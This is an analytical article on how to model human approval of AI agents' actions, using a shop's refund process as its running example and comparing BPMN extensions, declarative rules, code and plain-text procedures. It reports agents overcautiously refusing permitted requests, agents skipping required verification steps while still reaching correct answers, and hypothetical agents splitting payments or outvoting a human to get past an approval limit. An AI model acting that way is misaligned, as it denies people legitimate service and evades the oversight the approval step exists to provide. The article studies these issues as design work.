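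The mark for human reflection makes sense as a note that somebody gives the agent feedback, but the shop would still need the clerk's user task, "Review refund", if a modeller put the mark on "Propose refund". A user task has a role that may claim it, a border for the 24-hour timer, and an arrow to a gateway where a rejected refund can leave the main path, and the reflection mark has none of these. BESSER has a field for the lane that carries out a cross-reflection, but its documentation gives no equivalent for naming a human reviewer.

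### What a trust score of 85 means

One of BESSER's samples is a lane called "Reviewers", representing three identical agents with a trust score of 85. The documentation gives no method for calculating that score. It could be the share of past proposals that people accepted unchanged, the result of a test, or a developer's guess. A refund agent may also be good at handling lost parcels and bad at judging damaged coffee machines, so a single score for its lane would be wrong for both. Scoring each task separately helps, although any measurement goes out of date when the developers switch to a new language model.

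*AgentSLA* (2025) offers one possible basis for a trust score. It defines a language for writing service level agreements for AI agents in a format that software can read. These agreements are contracts about the quality a supplier has to deliver. A shop could require, for example, that the agent gets the refund amount right in 95% of cases, and then measure whether it does. Someone would still have to decide how to combine several such measures into one score.

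Combining the scores of several agents is harder still, and this is what Ait and colleagues meant to tackle under the name of uncertainty propagation. Suppose that 85 means each of the three reviewers is right 85% of the time, and that they decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

However, the three agents are identical, so they will probably tend to make the same mistakes. If they always fail together, the majority is right only 85% of the time and two of them contribute nothing. The scores alone can't show how close a real team is to either figure.

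BESSER does not do this calculation. In the sample, the gateway where the reviewers vote also has a score of 85, entered by hand like the others. The software checks that scores are between 0 and 100. When it imports a diagram from its web editor, it changes anything higher to 100, so a modeller who accidentally types 850 there could end up with a fully trusted agent.

BESSER's exported file also doesn't specify what an engine should do with the score. An engine could, for instance, send a refund to a clerk whenever the agent's score is below 90, but the file contains no such rule, so agents with scores of 20 and 95 would follow the same arrows. Even a well-measured score would be a poor reason to skip the clerk's review of refunds above €200. That limit exists because large mistakes are expensive, and a wrong €500 refund costs the same however rarely the agent makes one. A low score could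 still be a sensible reason to add reviews below the limit.

### Rules for settling a vote

Work on governance has made more progress. *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a textual language for specifying how to make decisions that a gateway symbol can only name. A policy in this language states which work it covers, who votes, how to count the votes and when voting closes. A program then applies the policy on GitHub, a website where developers review and combine code. The program records each vote with its time and reason, and accepts or rejects the proposed change at the deadline.

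Modellers can combine policies, which is useful for approval steps. For example, they could require both a majority of the agents and the consent of a named human leader. This would prevent the agents from outvoting her, which they could do at a gateway marked only "majority vote".

Under the paper's sample policy, an agent can pass a change that the only human voter opposes. The policy names three maintainers but excludes Paul, which leaves Joe, a human whose vote has a weight of 0.7, and Mike, an agent with a confidence of 0.8. A change passes with 40% of the vote, so Mike's vote is enough even if Joe votes against it. Ait and colleagues include this policy to illustrate the syntax, but a domain expert who saw only a gateway labelled "Vote" would probably assume that the human maintainer had agreed.

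In an example from Modeling Languages' *Bridging governance gaps in human agent collaboration*, each agent's voting weight depends on how confident it is in its result. An overconfident agent would then have more influence than a cautious one that is right more often.

BESSER lets a modeller attach a policy to a merging gateway, but it stores the policy as text without interpreting it. It would presumably save a policy that names a role nobody holds. The program that enforces policies works with GitHub, so it would not count votes on a refund handled by an ordinary process engine.

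### BPMN4CAI and the handover to a human

*BPMN4CAI* (Eger, Rose and Dinter, 2025) starts from chatbots and voice assistants and sets out 16 requirements. These cover compatibility with the BPMN standard, conversation in natural language, flexible decisions, access to outside data, and traceability. Under the traceability requirements, the model has to make the AI's decisions visible, allow complex requests to go to a human, and show which information goes with them.

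Eger and colleagues compared these requirements with standard BPMN, concluded that it falls short, and defined six new elements. Four are tasks for holding a conversation, calling another program, fetching data and storing context. The other two are an AI Decision Gateway and a Human Escalation Event, where "escalation" has its everyday sense of a handover to a human. The event has fields for the reason, the person who takes over and the data that person receives.

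Their example is an insurance consultation. A customer describes what she needs, and the agent fetches her data and information about the products. The AI Decision Gateway then leads either to a recommendation or to the Human Escalation Event, where a human adviser takes over with the context of the conversation.

The data field could improve the refund process, whose diagram doesn't show whether the clerk sees the whole case or only "€500" and two buttons. With the new event, the model would specify that the clerk gets the customer's email, the order history and the agent's reason for giving up. But the event covers only cases that the agent gives up on. If the agent is confident and wrong, the insurance customer gets the bad recommendation with no adviser involved. An approval step has to catch those cases too, so it also belongs after the recommendation.

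The AI Decision Gateway is riskier. It replaces fixed rules with what Eger and colleagues call data-driven evaluation, which modellers adjust through criteria and a threshold. If the shop used it in place of "Over €200?", an AI's assessment would determine whether a clerk saw the case. In BESSER, by contrast, an exclusive gateway cannot be agentic, so "Over €200?" would stay an ordinary diamond.

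#### Which of these elements are new?

*Extending BPMN to Enable the Pre-Modelling of Flexibility* describes two methods for designing extensions. The method of Stroppi and colleagues, which Ait and colleagues followed, is purely technical and can produce elements that duplicate existing ones. In the method of Braun and colleagues, the designer also checks whether each proposed element is necessary or whether a few extra attributes on an existing symbol would do.

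Eger and colleagues did a check of this kind, but they seem to have judged the standard too harshly. A service task can have an AI assess a case and write a score into the case data, and an exclusive gateway can then test that score. A user task's form can show the clerk as much context as fits. Several of the new elements are mainly convenient places to put settings, such as which language model to use and how varied its answers should be.

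The case is stronger for a symbol showing that an agent performs a task. Standard BPMN has no icon that distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program, and the difference matters when deciding where to put an approval. Even Fillies and colleagues, who defend standard BPMN, added a custom agentic task type to their tool.

The evidence for BPMN4CAI is thin. Eger and colleagues modelled one insurance process and produced a valid file from it, and they call the result a proof of concept. They admit that some of their task types overlap and that the notation has no intuitive way to show less technical modellers what information a handover includes. They also found that BPMN soon reaches its limits when an agent's decisions keep changing the path, and they suggest that such processes may need sets of rules instead.

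### Readers and tools that don't know the symbols

Ait and colleagues based their symbols on Daniel Moody's principles for visual notations in *The "Physics" of Notations* (2009). These include using one symbol for each concept, making symbols clearly different, and choosing shapes that suggest their meaning. An agent icon on a lane does well by these standards. The letter codes that distinguish one mode or strategy from another do worse, because Moody warns against using text to tell symbols apart. Readers notice a different shape at a glance, but they have to read a letter and remember what it stands for.

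A clerk who sees the diagram twice a year is unlikely to remember what the symbol means. Writing "Maintainer chooses" beside the diamond would take up more space but need no key. This is a guess, since neither Ait and colleagues nor Eger and colleagues tested their symbols on domain experts.

Software that doesn't know the symbols may not be able to interpret what the extensions add. Both extensions put their additions in extension elements, a part of the BPMN file that the standard reserves for this purpose. In a sample from BESSER, the task "Review" has its name and type in the standard part of the file, and its trust score and reflection mode in the extension elements.

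Other BPMN tools can open an extended BPMN file and draw the standard parts. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) acknowledges this compatibility as an advantage of extending BPMN. It instead proposes a separate language for software development by people and agents, giving up compatibility to build in enforcement from the start.

Compatibility can do harm in approval steps. The "Review" task is in the lane of three reviewing agents, but its type is a user task. A tool that ignores the extension would draw a human figure on it, and a reader would conclude that a person does the review. The file stores the "Vote" gateway as a parallel gateway, so an ordinary engine would wait for a token from every path and then continue, however the agents had voted. In the refund process, it could pay a refund that every reviewer had rejected, unless a later gateway tested the result.

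The standard has a setting that marks an extension as one a tool must understand to process the model correctly, but it is off by default. Modellers can avoid most of the danger by drawing every approval with a standard user task and an exclusive gateway, and using the extension only for details that don't affect who has to approve.

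## The view that agents need rules, not a fixed sequence

Eger and colleagues suspected that a process in which an agent keeps changing the path may need a set of rules instead of a diagram. The manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) builds a research programme on a similar idea. It grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Its 18 authors, including Dumas, Fournier and Limonad, work at universities and at companies such as IBM and SAP.

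Their argument depends on the difference between automation and autonomy. Automated software follows predefined steps exactly, which suits BPMN. An autonomous agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so the deployer mainly has to specify its frame, meaning the limits it must work within. Dumas and colleagues found no BPMN construct for these limits.

### What belongs in a frame

In the manifesto, a frame can apply to a type of agent, a process or a whole organisation, and it can change over time. Its rules are obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The refund agent might be obliged to answer every request, permitted to pay up to €200 on its own, and prohibited from paying more before a clerk approves.

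Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles student assignments and must reject any that arrive after the deadline. This requirement belongs to what they call the normative frame, which covers what the agent must, may and must not do. An operational frame adds instructions for how to do this. Here, the instructions are to look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and email the student about the rejection. A modeller could draw these steps as three BPMN tasks connected by arrows.

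They then suggest replacing the three instructions with one prohibition: the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could now send the email and update the database in either order.

However, the prohibition lets the agent omit steps as well as reorder them. An agent that never deletes the assignment never has to tell the student anything, and no rule requires the database entry any more. A university that wanted both the message and the entry would have to add two obligations. More generally, a rule forgotten in a frame can let the agent do something that nobody wanted, whereas an arrow forgotten in a BPMN model prevents it from doing something useful.

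The manifesto deliberately leaves open how to build this, and it lists how to elicit and specify frames among its unsolved problems. One of its suggestions is to start from existing declarative languages and add explicit obligations and permissions.

### DECLARE and the approval rule

A declarative model lists activities and rules, and allows any sequence that breaks none of the rules. DECLARE, one of the best-known languages for such models, has ready-made rule templates. The definitions below follow *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues, 2015), and the examples come from the refund process.

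| Template | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| exactly(a, n) | a happens exactly n times | Notify the customer exactly once |
| precedence(a, b) | b can happen only if a has happened before | Look up the order before asking the customer anything |
| response(a, b) | If a happens, b must happen at some point afterwards | Notify the customer after paying |
| chain response(a, b) | If a happens, b must come directly afterwards | Record a payment immediately after making it |
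| negative coexistence(a, b) | a and b never happen in the same case | Never both refuse and pay a refund |

An arrow in the ad-hoc sub-process couldn't express the precedence rule in the example, because it would force the agent to ask a question after every look-up. The rule only stops the agent from asking before it has done a look-up.

Behind each template is a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier point" to ordinary logic. Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning*, use a version of DECLARE whose formulas can also test data and time. In that version, the rule "no payment over €200 before approval" looks like this:

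```
G( (Pay ∧ Pay.amount > 200) → O( Review ∧ Review.decision = approved ) )
```

G means "at every point in the case", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "at this point or an earlier one". So whenever a payment over €200 happens, a review that ended in approval must already have happened. To test the rule, one checks it against a trace, the list of steps in a single case:

```
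Satisfies the rule:
    Look up order, Propose (500), Review (approved), Pay (500)

Breaks the rule:
    Look up order, Propose (500), Pay (500), Review (approved)
```

In both traces, only the payment activates the rule. In the trace that satisfies the rule, an approval comes before the payment. In the other, only the proposal and the look-up come before it, and the clerk's later approval can't undo the violation. A trace with a €150 payment and no review also satisfies the rule, because a payment of that amount doesn't activate it.

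The formula has gaps that the BPMN version of the refund process doesn't have. After one approval, the agent could pay €500 twice, since both payments have an approval somewhere before them. The template called alternate precedence closes this gap:

```
G( (Pay ∧ Pay.amount > 200)
   → Y( ¬(Pay ∧ Pay.amount > 200) S (Review ∧ Review.decision = approved) ) )
```

Y means "at the previous step", ¬ means "not", and S means "since". Each large payment now needs an earlier approval, with no other large payment in between.

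The agent could still get approval for €250 and pay €500. Each condition in this version of DECLARE tests the data of one event, so preventing this would require a further condition that compares the two amounts. The agent could also pay €500 as four payments of €125, none of which activates the rule. In the BPMN process, the token normally reaches "Pay refund" once, so the sequence prevents repeated and split payments even if the designer didn't anticipate them.

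A rule can also include a deadline. Wittlinger and colleagues give an example from hip fracture treatment, where surgery must follow within 36 hours of the assessment if the patient's temperature is normal. The shop could similarly require a review within 24 hours of a proposal. But this rule would only make a late review a violation. Sending the case to a supervisor, as the BPMN timer does, would require another rule.

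Wittlinger and colleagues' tool recommends how to continue an unfinished case. It looks for the continuation with the lowest total cost, where breaking a rule adds to the cost, and also tries to save time. It may therefore recommend breaking a rule if the alternatives have a higher total cost. That makes sense for conflicting medical guidelines, but a domain expert who wrote "no payment over €200 before approval" would presumably expect no exceptions.

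Other software enforces rules without exception. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that restricts what a language model can generate so that the agent's actions follow rules about their order. In benchmark tests, agents under its control obeyed the rules every time. However, AGENT-C enforces rules as written, so it would not prevent mistakes that the rules fail to cover.

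### DCR graphs

Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs need fewer kinds of rule. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala introduced them in 2010, according to Jalali (2021), in *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR*. A DCR graph shows activities as boxes and connects them with a few types of arrow:

- With a **condition** from a to b, b can't happen until a has happened.
- With a **response** from a to b, b becomes pending whenever a happens, and the case can't finish until b happens too.
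- An **exclusion** takes an activity out of the process, and an **inclusion** puts it back.
- With a **milestone** from a to b, b can't happen while a is pending.

For refunds over €200, part of the graph could be:

```
Approve refund  -- condition -->  Pay refund
Approve refund  -- milestone -->  Pay refund
Change amount   -- response  -->  Approve refund
Pay refund      -- exclusion -->  Pay refund
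Pay refund      -- response  -->  Notify customer
```

Suppose a clerk approves €500, and the customer then writes that an expensive accessory is broken as well. The agent changes the amount to €600. The response arrow makes the approval pending again, and the milestone blocks the payment until the clerk has approved the new amount. Under the precedence formula, the old approval would have been enough to allow the €600 payment. After the payment, "Pay refund" excludes itself, so the agent can't pay twice, and the case stays open until the customer has been told.

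Software can also easily calculate from a DCR graph which activities are possible at any moment. It could give an agent that list, much as Camunda's engine lists the steps in an ad-hoc sub-process, except that this list would change as the case develops.

DCR is used in government. According to *DisCoveR* (2020), a process engine from the company DCR Solutions is part of WorkZone, a case-management product used by over 70% of Danish central government institutions, but the share that model their own work as DCR graphs could be much lower.

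### CMMN and Flowable's agent

Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN), the OMG standard that Flowable recommends for less predictable work, looks more like BPMN. In Jalali's description, a folder represents the whole case and contains tasks, milestones, and stages. Stages group other elements, as sub-processes do in BPMN. A sentry on a task's border represents a condition that must hold before the task becomes available. A dashed outline marks a discretionary task, which a worker can add to the case if it seems useful.

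In the refund case, "Pay refund" could have two sentries, one for amounts up to €200 and one for a clerk's approval, either of which would make the task available. CMMN's default is safer for a payment than DCR's, because CMMN tasks happen only once unless the modeller marks them as repeatable, whereas DCR activities can repeat unless the modeller prevents it.

Flowable's *Orchestrator Agent Deep Dive* explains how the company adds an agent to such a case. The agent runs whenever the case changes, for example when a customer replies or a clerk finishes a task. It looks for intents, which are signals the modeller has described in words, such as a customer's wish to close an account. It then looks at the steps the modeller has opened to it and whose conditions hold. Depending on the settings, it either suggests a step to a person or starts the step itself. It can't start "Pay refund" while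 both sentries block it.

Flowable offers this agent only in CMMN, because the agent has to react to a changing case. It recommends BPMN for agents with narrow jobs such as classifying a document. In its experience, customers often start with CMMN and add BPMN processes once they see which patterns recur. Flowable sells tools for both standards, so it has less reason than most vendors to favour either.

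A clerk who accepts the suggestion to start "Pay refund" has agreed to start that step, but may never have looked at the amount or the evidence, so the shop would still need a separate review task. If that review started only when the agent detected an "unusual refund" intent, the shop would run the same risk as with BPMN4CAI's AI Decision Gateway.

### How well people understand declarative models

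Rules are useful as an agreement between domain experts and developers only if both can read them. Haisjackl and colleagues gave four real-world DECLARE models to nine academics, each with at least two and a half years of modelling experience, and asked them to explain the models aloud. The models had 8 to 26 activities and 7 to 45 rules. Half of the models each person saw had sub-processes.

The participants consistently tried to describe the process as a sequence, although the models didn't contain one. They looked for a first activity, and if they couldn't find one, they started with the last activity or in the top left corner. One said, "I've got no clue where to start in this model". They had little trouble with most individual rules, and they had a sheet of definitions to consult.

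The exception was precedence. Four of the nine misread "b only after a" as "after a, do b". This is worrying because the approval rule is a precedence rule. Someone who made the same mistake would think the shop must pay after an approval, and might not notice that it must not pay without one. Haisjackl and colleagues point out that the precedence symbol closely resembles the arrow in sequence-based notations such as BPMN.

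Combinations of rules were harder still. Two rules can together forbid something that neither forbids alone, which Haisjackl and colleagues call a hidden dependency. For example, the table above includes the rules "notify the customer exactly once" and "notify the customer after paying". If the agent notifies the customer before paying, it has used its only notification and can no longer pay without breaking a rule. Participants mentioned a hidden dependency in only 8 of the 36 models they described, and five of those eight were in the smallest process.

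The arrows seemed to mislead people, so Haisjackl and Zugal (2015) tested whether text would work better in *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*. Nine students in Innsbruck, who had attended a lecture on declarative models and done several exercises, each answered questions about one graphical and one textual model.

| | Graphical | Textual |
|---|---|---|
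| Correct answers | 79% | 74% |
| Average time, first process | 28 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Average time, second process | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Mental effort (scale of 1 to 7), first process | 3.68 | 4.47 |
| Mental effort (scale of 1 to 7), second process | 3.96 | 4.48 |

Students were faster with the diagrams in both cases, but the difference in accuracy was small and inconsistent. For the first process, they were more accurate with the text, at 82% against 77%. The study had only nine students and no statistical tests, so its results are weak evidence. The text was also unlike ordinary prose. It consisted of a list of activities, a list of rules and a list connecting the two, so readers had to move back and forth between them. Students might have done better with a policy written in plain sentences.

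Other studies asked people for their opinions. In one by Jalali, 20 master's students who had practised DCR and CMMN for about eight weeks gave the languages a median rating of around 5 out of 7 for both usefulness and ease of use. Jalali also describes an earlier workshop in which ten professionals found DECLARE and DCR easy to learn. However, people who find a language easy may still misread it. In an experiment by Pichler and colleagues, 27 students understood imperative models better than declarative ones.

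#### Danish case workers and DCR graphs

None of these participants were domain experts in the relevant sense. *A Framework for Enhancing the Modeling and Comprehension of Declarative Process Models* (Abbad Andaloussi, 2021) studied a group that came closer, as part of a project whose goal was for municipal employees to maintain models of the law themselves. Fifteen people, some employees of a Danish municipality and the others academics, answered questions about a DCR graph of the rules on benefits for young people with special needs. They could also consult the relevant passages of the law and a simulation that let them try out a case step by step. Abbad Andaloussi tracked their eye movements and asked them afterwards what they had been thinking.

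The municipal employees relied more on the text of the law, while the academics relied more on the graph. The employees had difficulty understanding what the graph meant, though they used it to find their way around the law. The simulation helped people in both groups understand the graph and check their assumptions, but some employees found it time-consuming. Some academics complained that the simulation was an inefficient way to check every possible path.

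In a separate study, 17 beginners, including municipal employees, turned a written description into a DCR graph. They could easily mark activities and roles in the text but struggled to find phrases that corresponded to particular DCR arrows. Both studies were small and exploratory, but they give a reason to show case workers the original policy and a few simulated cases alongside the graph, since a signature on the graph alone may not mean much.

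### More room for the agent, more work for the reader

The refund agent has four steps to choose from in its ad-hoc sub-process. If it can use each step at most once, it has 65 possible sequences, including the one in which it does nothing. The rule that it must look up the order before asking the customer leaves 35. Writing that rule takes one line, which is easier than drawing 35 paths.

That line is little help to a reader who wants to know what will happen to a customer's request, because she has to work out the possible sequences in her head. If she wants to know whether the shop can pay €500 without a clerk, a rule is more direct than a diagram, because in a diagram she would have to follow every path that leads to "Pay refund". But she also has to be sure that no other rule is missing, which is harder because she can't see a missing rule.

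### Keeping the main flow and adding rules

Calvanese and colleagues expect organisations to mix the two approaches. In one of their examples, employees and agents can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system, which enforces a rule requiring approval from two people. This part of the process stays fixed, but the agents have freedom elsewhere.

Alman, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames*, define precisely how drawn flows and rules can work together. A frame contains several models, each of which ignores any activity that it doesn't mention. The frame accepts a trace if every model accepts its own part of it:

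```
ρ|Σᵢ ∈ L(Pᵢ)   for every model i
```

Here ρ is the trace, Σᵢ is the set of activities in model i, ρ|Σᵢ is the trace with all other activities removed, and L(Pᵢ) is the set of traces that model i allows.

This would solve the problem of the recalled coffee machine, for which the BPMN model had no path. Suppose the main flow requires "Propose refund", "Review refund" and "Pay refund" in that order, and the agent warns the customer about the recall after proposing the refund. The frame accepts the case because the three steps still occur in the right order and the warning doesn't count as a deviation from the main flow.

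The same tolerance would let the agent send the customer a €500 voucher without approval if no model mentioned vouchers. Alman and colleagues recognise that somebody has to decide whether activities outside the frame are allowed or forbidden. Forbidding them seems the only sensible default when they cost the shop money.

Hidden dependencies can also arise between a rule and a drawn flow. In an example by Alman and colleagues, one flow contains step B and another contains step K, which can happen only once. A rule requires K after every B. If K happens first, B becomes impossible, although neither flow shows a connection between the two steps.

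Abbad Andaloussi reviewed 30 publications on hybrid models. Some authors put rules and arrows in the same diagram, and others give each sub-process its own language. A separate line of research keeps a BPMN diagram for the general flow and attaches business rules as text, so that an organisation can change a rule without redrawing the process. Few of the studies looked at how people use such combinations.

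For the refund process, the most promising option is probably a BPMN main flow with a few rules inside the ad-hoc sub-process. The clerk's review and the payment would stay on a drawn path, so nobody would have to infer their order. The rules would cover only the agent's four preparatory steps. Rules for so few steps should be manageable, since most of the hidden dependencies that Haisjackl and colleagues' participants noticed were in the smallest process.

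Someone still has to write the rules. Calvanese and colleagues suggest that language models could draft them from written policies, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that language models can do this for AGENT-C. A domain expert would then have to check each formula against the policy, which she may have written herself. Simulated cases would help her more than the formula would, especially cases the rules should reject, such as a €500 refund made in four payments.

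## The view that code or plain text serves better

Some people use no process notation because they already have a program or a written policy that describes the process. One group writes the agent's workflow as a program, which calls a function when it needs approval. A developer may see no reason to draw a process that the program already contains. Another group writes the procedure in ordinary language, and the agent reads it as instructions. A domain expert who has to check formulas against a policy she wrote may wonder why the policy can't be the specification.

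OpenAI now recommends code or plain language for agent workflows. The AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* describes a canvas for drawing these workflows, which OpenAI released in October 2025. In a June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit*, OpenAI announced that it would close the canvas on 30 November. It recommended its programming kit for workflows that should continue as code, and agents that customers set up in plain language for the rest.

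There is a good case for specifying agent workflows in code or plain text instead of BPMN. Developers already track versions of their code, test it automatically and review each other's changes, and people need no training to use plain text. BPMN requires its own editor, its own engine and people who know the symbols. The parts of a BPMN model that matter most to an agent, such as conditions, forms and instructions, are code or prose anyway.

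### An approval as a function call

In LangGraph, the framework that SemTalk translates BPMN into, a developer can put the whole approval step inside the tool that makes the payment. LangChain shows this pattern with a tool for booking hotels. For refunds, it could look like this:

```python
def pay_refund(order_id: str, amount: float):
    """Pay a refund to the customer."""
    if amount > 200:
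        answer = interrupt({"order": order_id, "amount": amount})
        if answer["decision"] != "approve":
            return "A clerk rejected this refund."
        amount = answer["amount"]
    send_payment(order_id, amount)
    return f"Paid €{amount}."
```

The agent can call `pay_refund` at any time, but a call for more than €200 stops at `interrupt` until somebody answers. The clerk can accept, change or reject the refund, because the program takes the final amount from her answer. The code also shows that she receives only an order number and an amount, which the BPMN diagram does not show. Like the approval formula, though, the code would still let the agent make four payments of €125 without approval.

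The 24-hour limit is easier in a durable-execution system, which records a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash or a long wait. In Temporal, one such system, the wait could look like this:

```python
try:
    await workflow.wait_condition(
        lambda: self.decision is not None,
        timeout=timedelta(hours=24),
    )
except asyncio.TimeoutError:
    await self.ask_supervisor()
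```

The program uses no computing power while it waits, according to Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. When the clerk answers or the time runs out, Temporal replays the recorded events and continues from the line of code where the program paused. The sample in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* also matches every decision to a particular request, so a late approval of a €500 proposal couldn't release a newer request for €600.

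Other suppliers offer much the same. Mistral's *Waiting for Conditions* describes approval waits with time limits in the AI lab's workflow software, and Restate lets an agent suspend itself until an approver responds. AGNT5 even uses a refund as its example, with a seven-day limit on the wait for approval.

A developer can check either piece of code in a few minutes. She can also write a test, run after every change, that requests €201, leaves the request unanswered and confirms that no money moves. A domain expert may understand `amount > 200` but would struggle to judge the code around it. For example, `interrupt` works by raising an exception, a signal that interrupts a program's normal execution. LangChain warns that a general error handler around the call will catch the exception, so the program never pauses and, depending on the lines that follow, could pay the €500.

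Unlike a BPMN user task, neither snippet specifies who may approve. A developer who uses `interrupt` has to build that part or connect another system. If the approval happens in another system, LangChain advises treating the answer only as a sign that the person has come back, and looking up the actual decision in that system.

### An approval as a written instruction

The same step in ordinary language could be:

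```
Refunds over €200
- You MUST get a clerk's approval before you pay.
- You MUST NOT split a refund to stay under the limit.
- If no clerk answers within 24 hours, ask a supervisor.
- If nobody answers, do not pay.
```

This text deals with split payments in one line, and a sensible agent would probably apply it to a €500 voucher too, although the text never mentions vouchers. Clerks, their manager and the shop's lawyer can all read it and check that the shop has chosen the right rules. They can't tell from the text whether the agent will follow those rules, but a developer can test that in the code.

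The capital letters come from a convention for internet standards, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD a recommendation. When Schabert and Peters (2026) rewrote industrial procedures in this style in *One Step at a Time*, the success rate of one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%. But the capitals alone made almost no difference. The version that helped also named the exact tool and data fields for each step, the thresholds and the unusual cases. A domain expert would need a developer's help to write that, so the text that agents follow best differs considerably from the policy she would write alone.

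Some developers combine readable text with code that enforces it. DZone's October 2026 tutorial *Pairing Goose With Quarkus Flow State Machines* uses a text file to list which operations an agent may carry out alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. A server reads the file at startup and applies it to every task the agent sends. The agent can analyse logs freely, for instance, but has to wait for approval before it puts new software into production. A domain expert could check such a list easily. However, the list sorts whole operations, so the €200 limit would need separate operations for small and large refunds, or more code.

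### How faithfully agents follow written procedures

The most important argument for plain text is that models keep getting better at following it. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, June 2025) tested agents on over 1,800 tasks with written operating procedures from ten industries. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. Later models do far better on similar tests. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a developer-reported score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the telecom part of τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy.

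Results on the same benchmark vary widely with the model and the set-up. Kang, Yu and Hwang (*PolicyGuide*, August 2026) ran GPT 5.4 four times on every task. They then added a second copy of the model that tracked the agent's position in a graph of the policy and told it which step was missing.

| Domain | Policy as text, average success | Policy as text, all four tries | With the graph tracker, all four tries |
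|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 62% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 61% |
| Telecom | 38% | 19% | 61% |

If every airline task were equally hard and the failures were random, the agent would succeed four times in a row on only about 17% of tasks (0.64⁴). The actual figure was 46%, so the agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. An organization could therefore find many of the difficult cases by testing. *PolicyGuard* (June 2026) reports the same 46% for GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks and about 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

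The tracker helped most in telecom, where the policy depends most on the order of steps. Kang and colleagues also tried pasting the graph into the agent's instructions without a tracker. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, this raised the share of tasks passed four times from 25% to only 33%, compared with 68% with the tracker. In retail, it made the agent perform worse. A graph seems to help mainly when something outside the agent tracks which step the agent has reached.

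Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by requiring flight cancellations that the policy prohibited.

#### Right answers without the checks

A high success rate can also hide skipped steps. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) scored the result and the procedure separately in 120 customer-service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Seven models reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required procedure in only 13.8% of runs. In one type of failure, an agent files a bank customer's dispute correctly but doesn't tell her that she has to confirm it in writing.

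The best model in that test, GLM-5.1, passed both checks in 21.7% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20.8%. A run failed if it missed any requirement, however minor. Another language model judged many of the requirements, and it agreed with a human expert in 88% of the runs the expert reviewed. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is too large for marking errors to explain.

Schabert and Peters found a similar problem in a procedure for checking the identity of business customers. Depending on the model, agents reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without using any of the required verification tools. A refund agent might propose €150 in the same way, without looking up the order, and nobody would notice if €150 happened to be right.

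Written rules can also make an agent too cautious. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (September 2026), agents with the procedure in their instructions refused 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted ones. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 70% without the written procedure to 58% with it. A program that checked each tool call against formal rules also stopped every forbidden banking request, while completion stayed at 70%.

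Two other tests are consistent with this. In *MANTRA* (May 2026), none of the six models reached very high compliance with procedures, and the weaker ones often changed records before looking anything up. *SupportAgentBench* (July 2026), a test by the vendor Adelante, measured how often agents handed a case to a human when they should have. GPT-5.5 did so every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 88% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 79%.

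#### One step at a time

Schabert and Peters also tested a compromise in which the procedure stayed as text, but a program gave the agent one step at a time and waited for a report on each before releasing the next. The share of runs in which agents followed the procedure rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. Correct answers from agents that had bypassed the procedure almost disappeared.

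However, Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When they required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with the step-by-step method. The method also cost two to three times as much, and agents did worse on some procedures with many branches because they couldn't look ahead. And a program that holds the sequence, releases one step and records the result already does much of a process engine's job.

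None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably score higher. Higher scores would be a reason to give agents more of the preparatory work in plain language, but a weaker reason to rely on an instruction for the approval itself. If an agent followed the €200 rule in 99.3% of cases, a shop with 1,000 large refunds a year would still pay about seven without a clerk's approval. An `if` statement or an exclusive gateway prevents this with almost no extra work, however good the model is.

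### The visual builders that developers use

Many developers draw their agents in tools unrelated to BPMN. Two well-known ones, OpenAI's Agent Builder and Flowise, closed in 2026. Flowise closed on 31 August, a year after the software company Workday bought it, according to Lebedel's *AI Agent Builder Sunset*. Another popular tool, n8n, lets users connect programs and agents on a similar canvas.

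The diagrams in OpenAI's and n8n's workflow tools only superficially resemble BPMN. OpenAI's *Node reference* describes a workflow as nodes, with connections that control the sequence. OMG publishes the rules for BPMN's gateways, but in OpenAI's product only the software determines what happens where two connections meet. Unlike a BPMN arrow, which only sets the order, an n8n connection also carries data from one node to the next.

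Agent Builder and BPMN differ more in how they handle human work. Agent Builder had a node for human approval, but it sent the request to the end user of the chat. That makes sense for an assistant that needs its owner's approval to send an email. In the refund process, however, the end user is the customer, who has an interest in approving her own €500 refund. A BPMN user task would send the request to a clerk instead.

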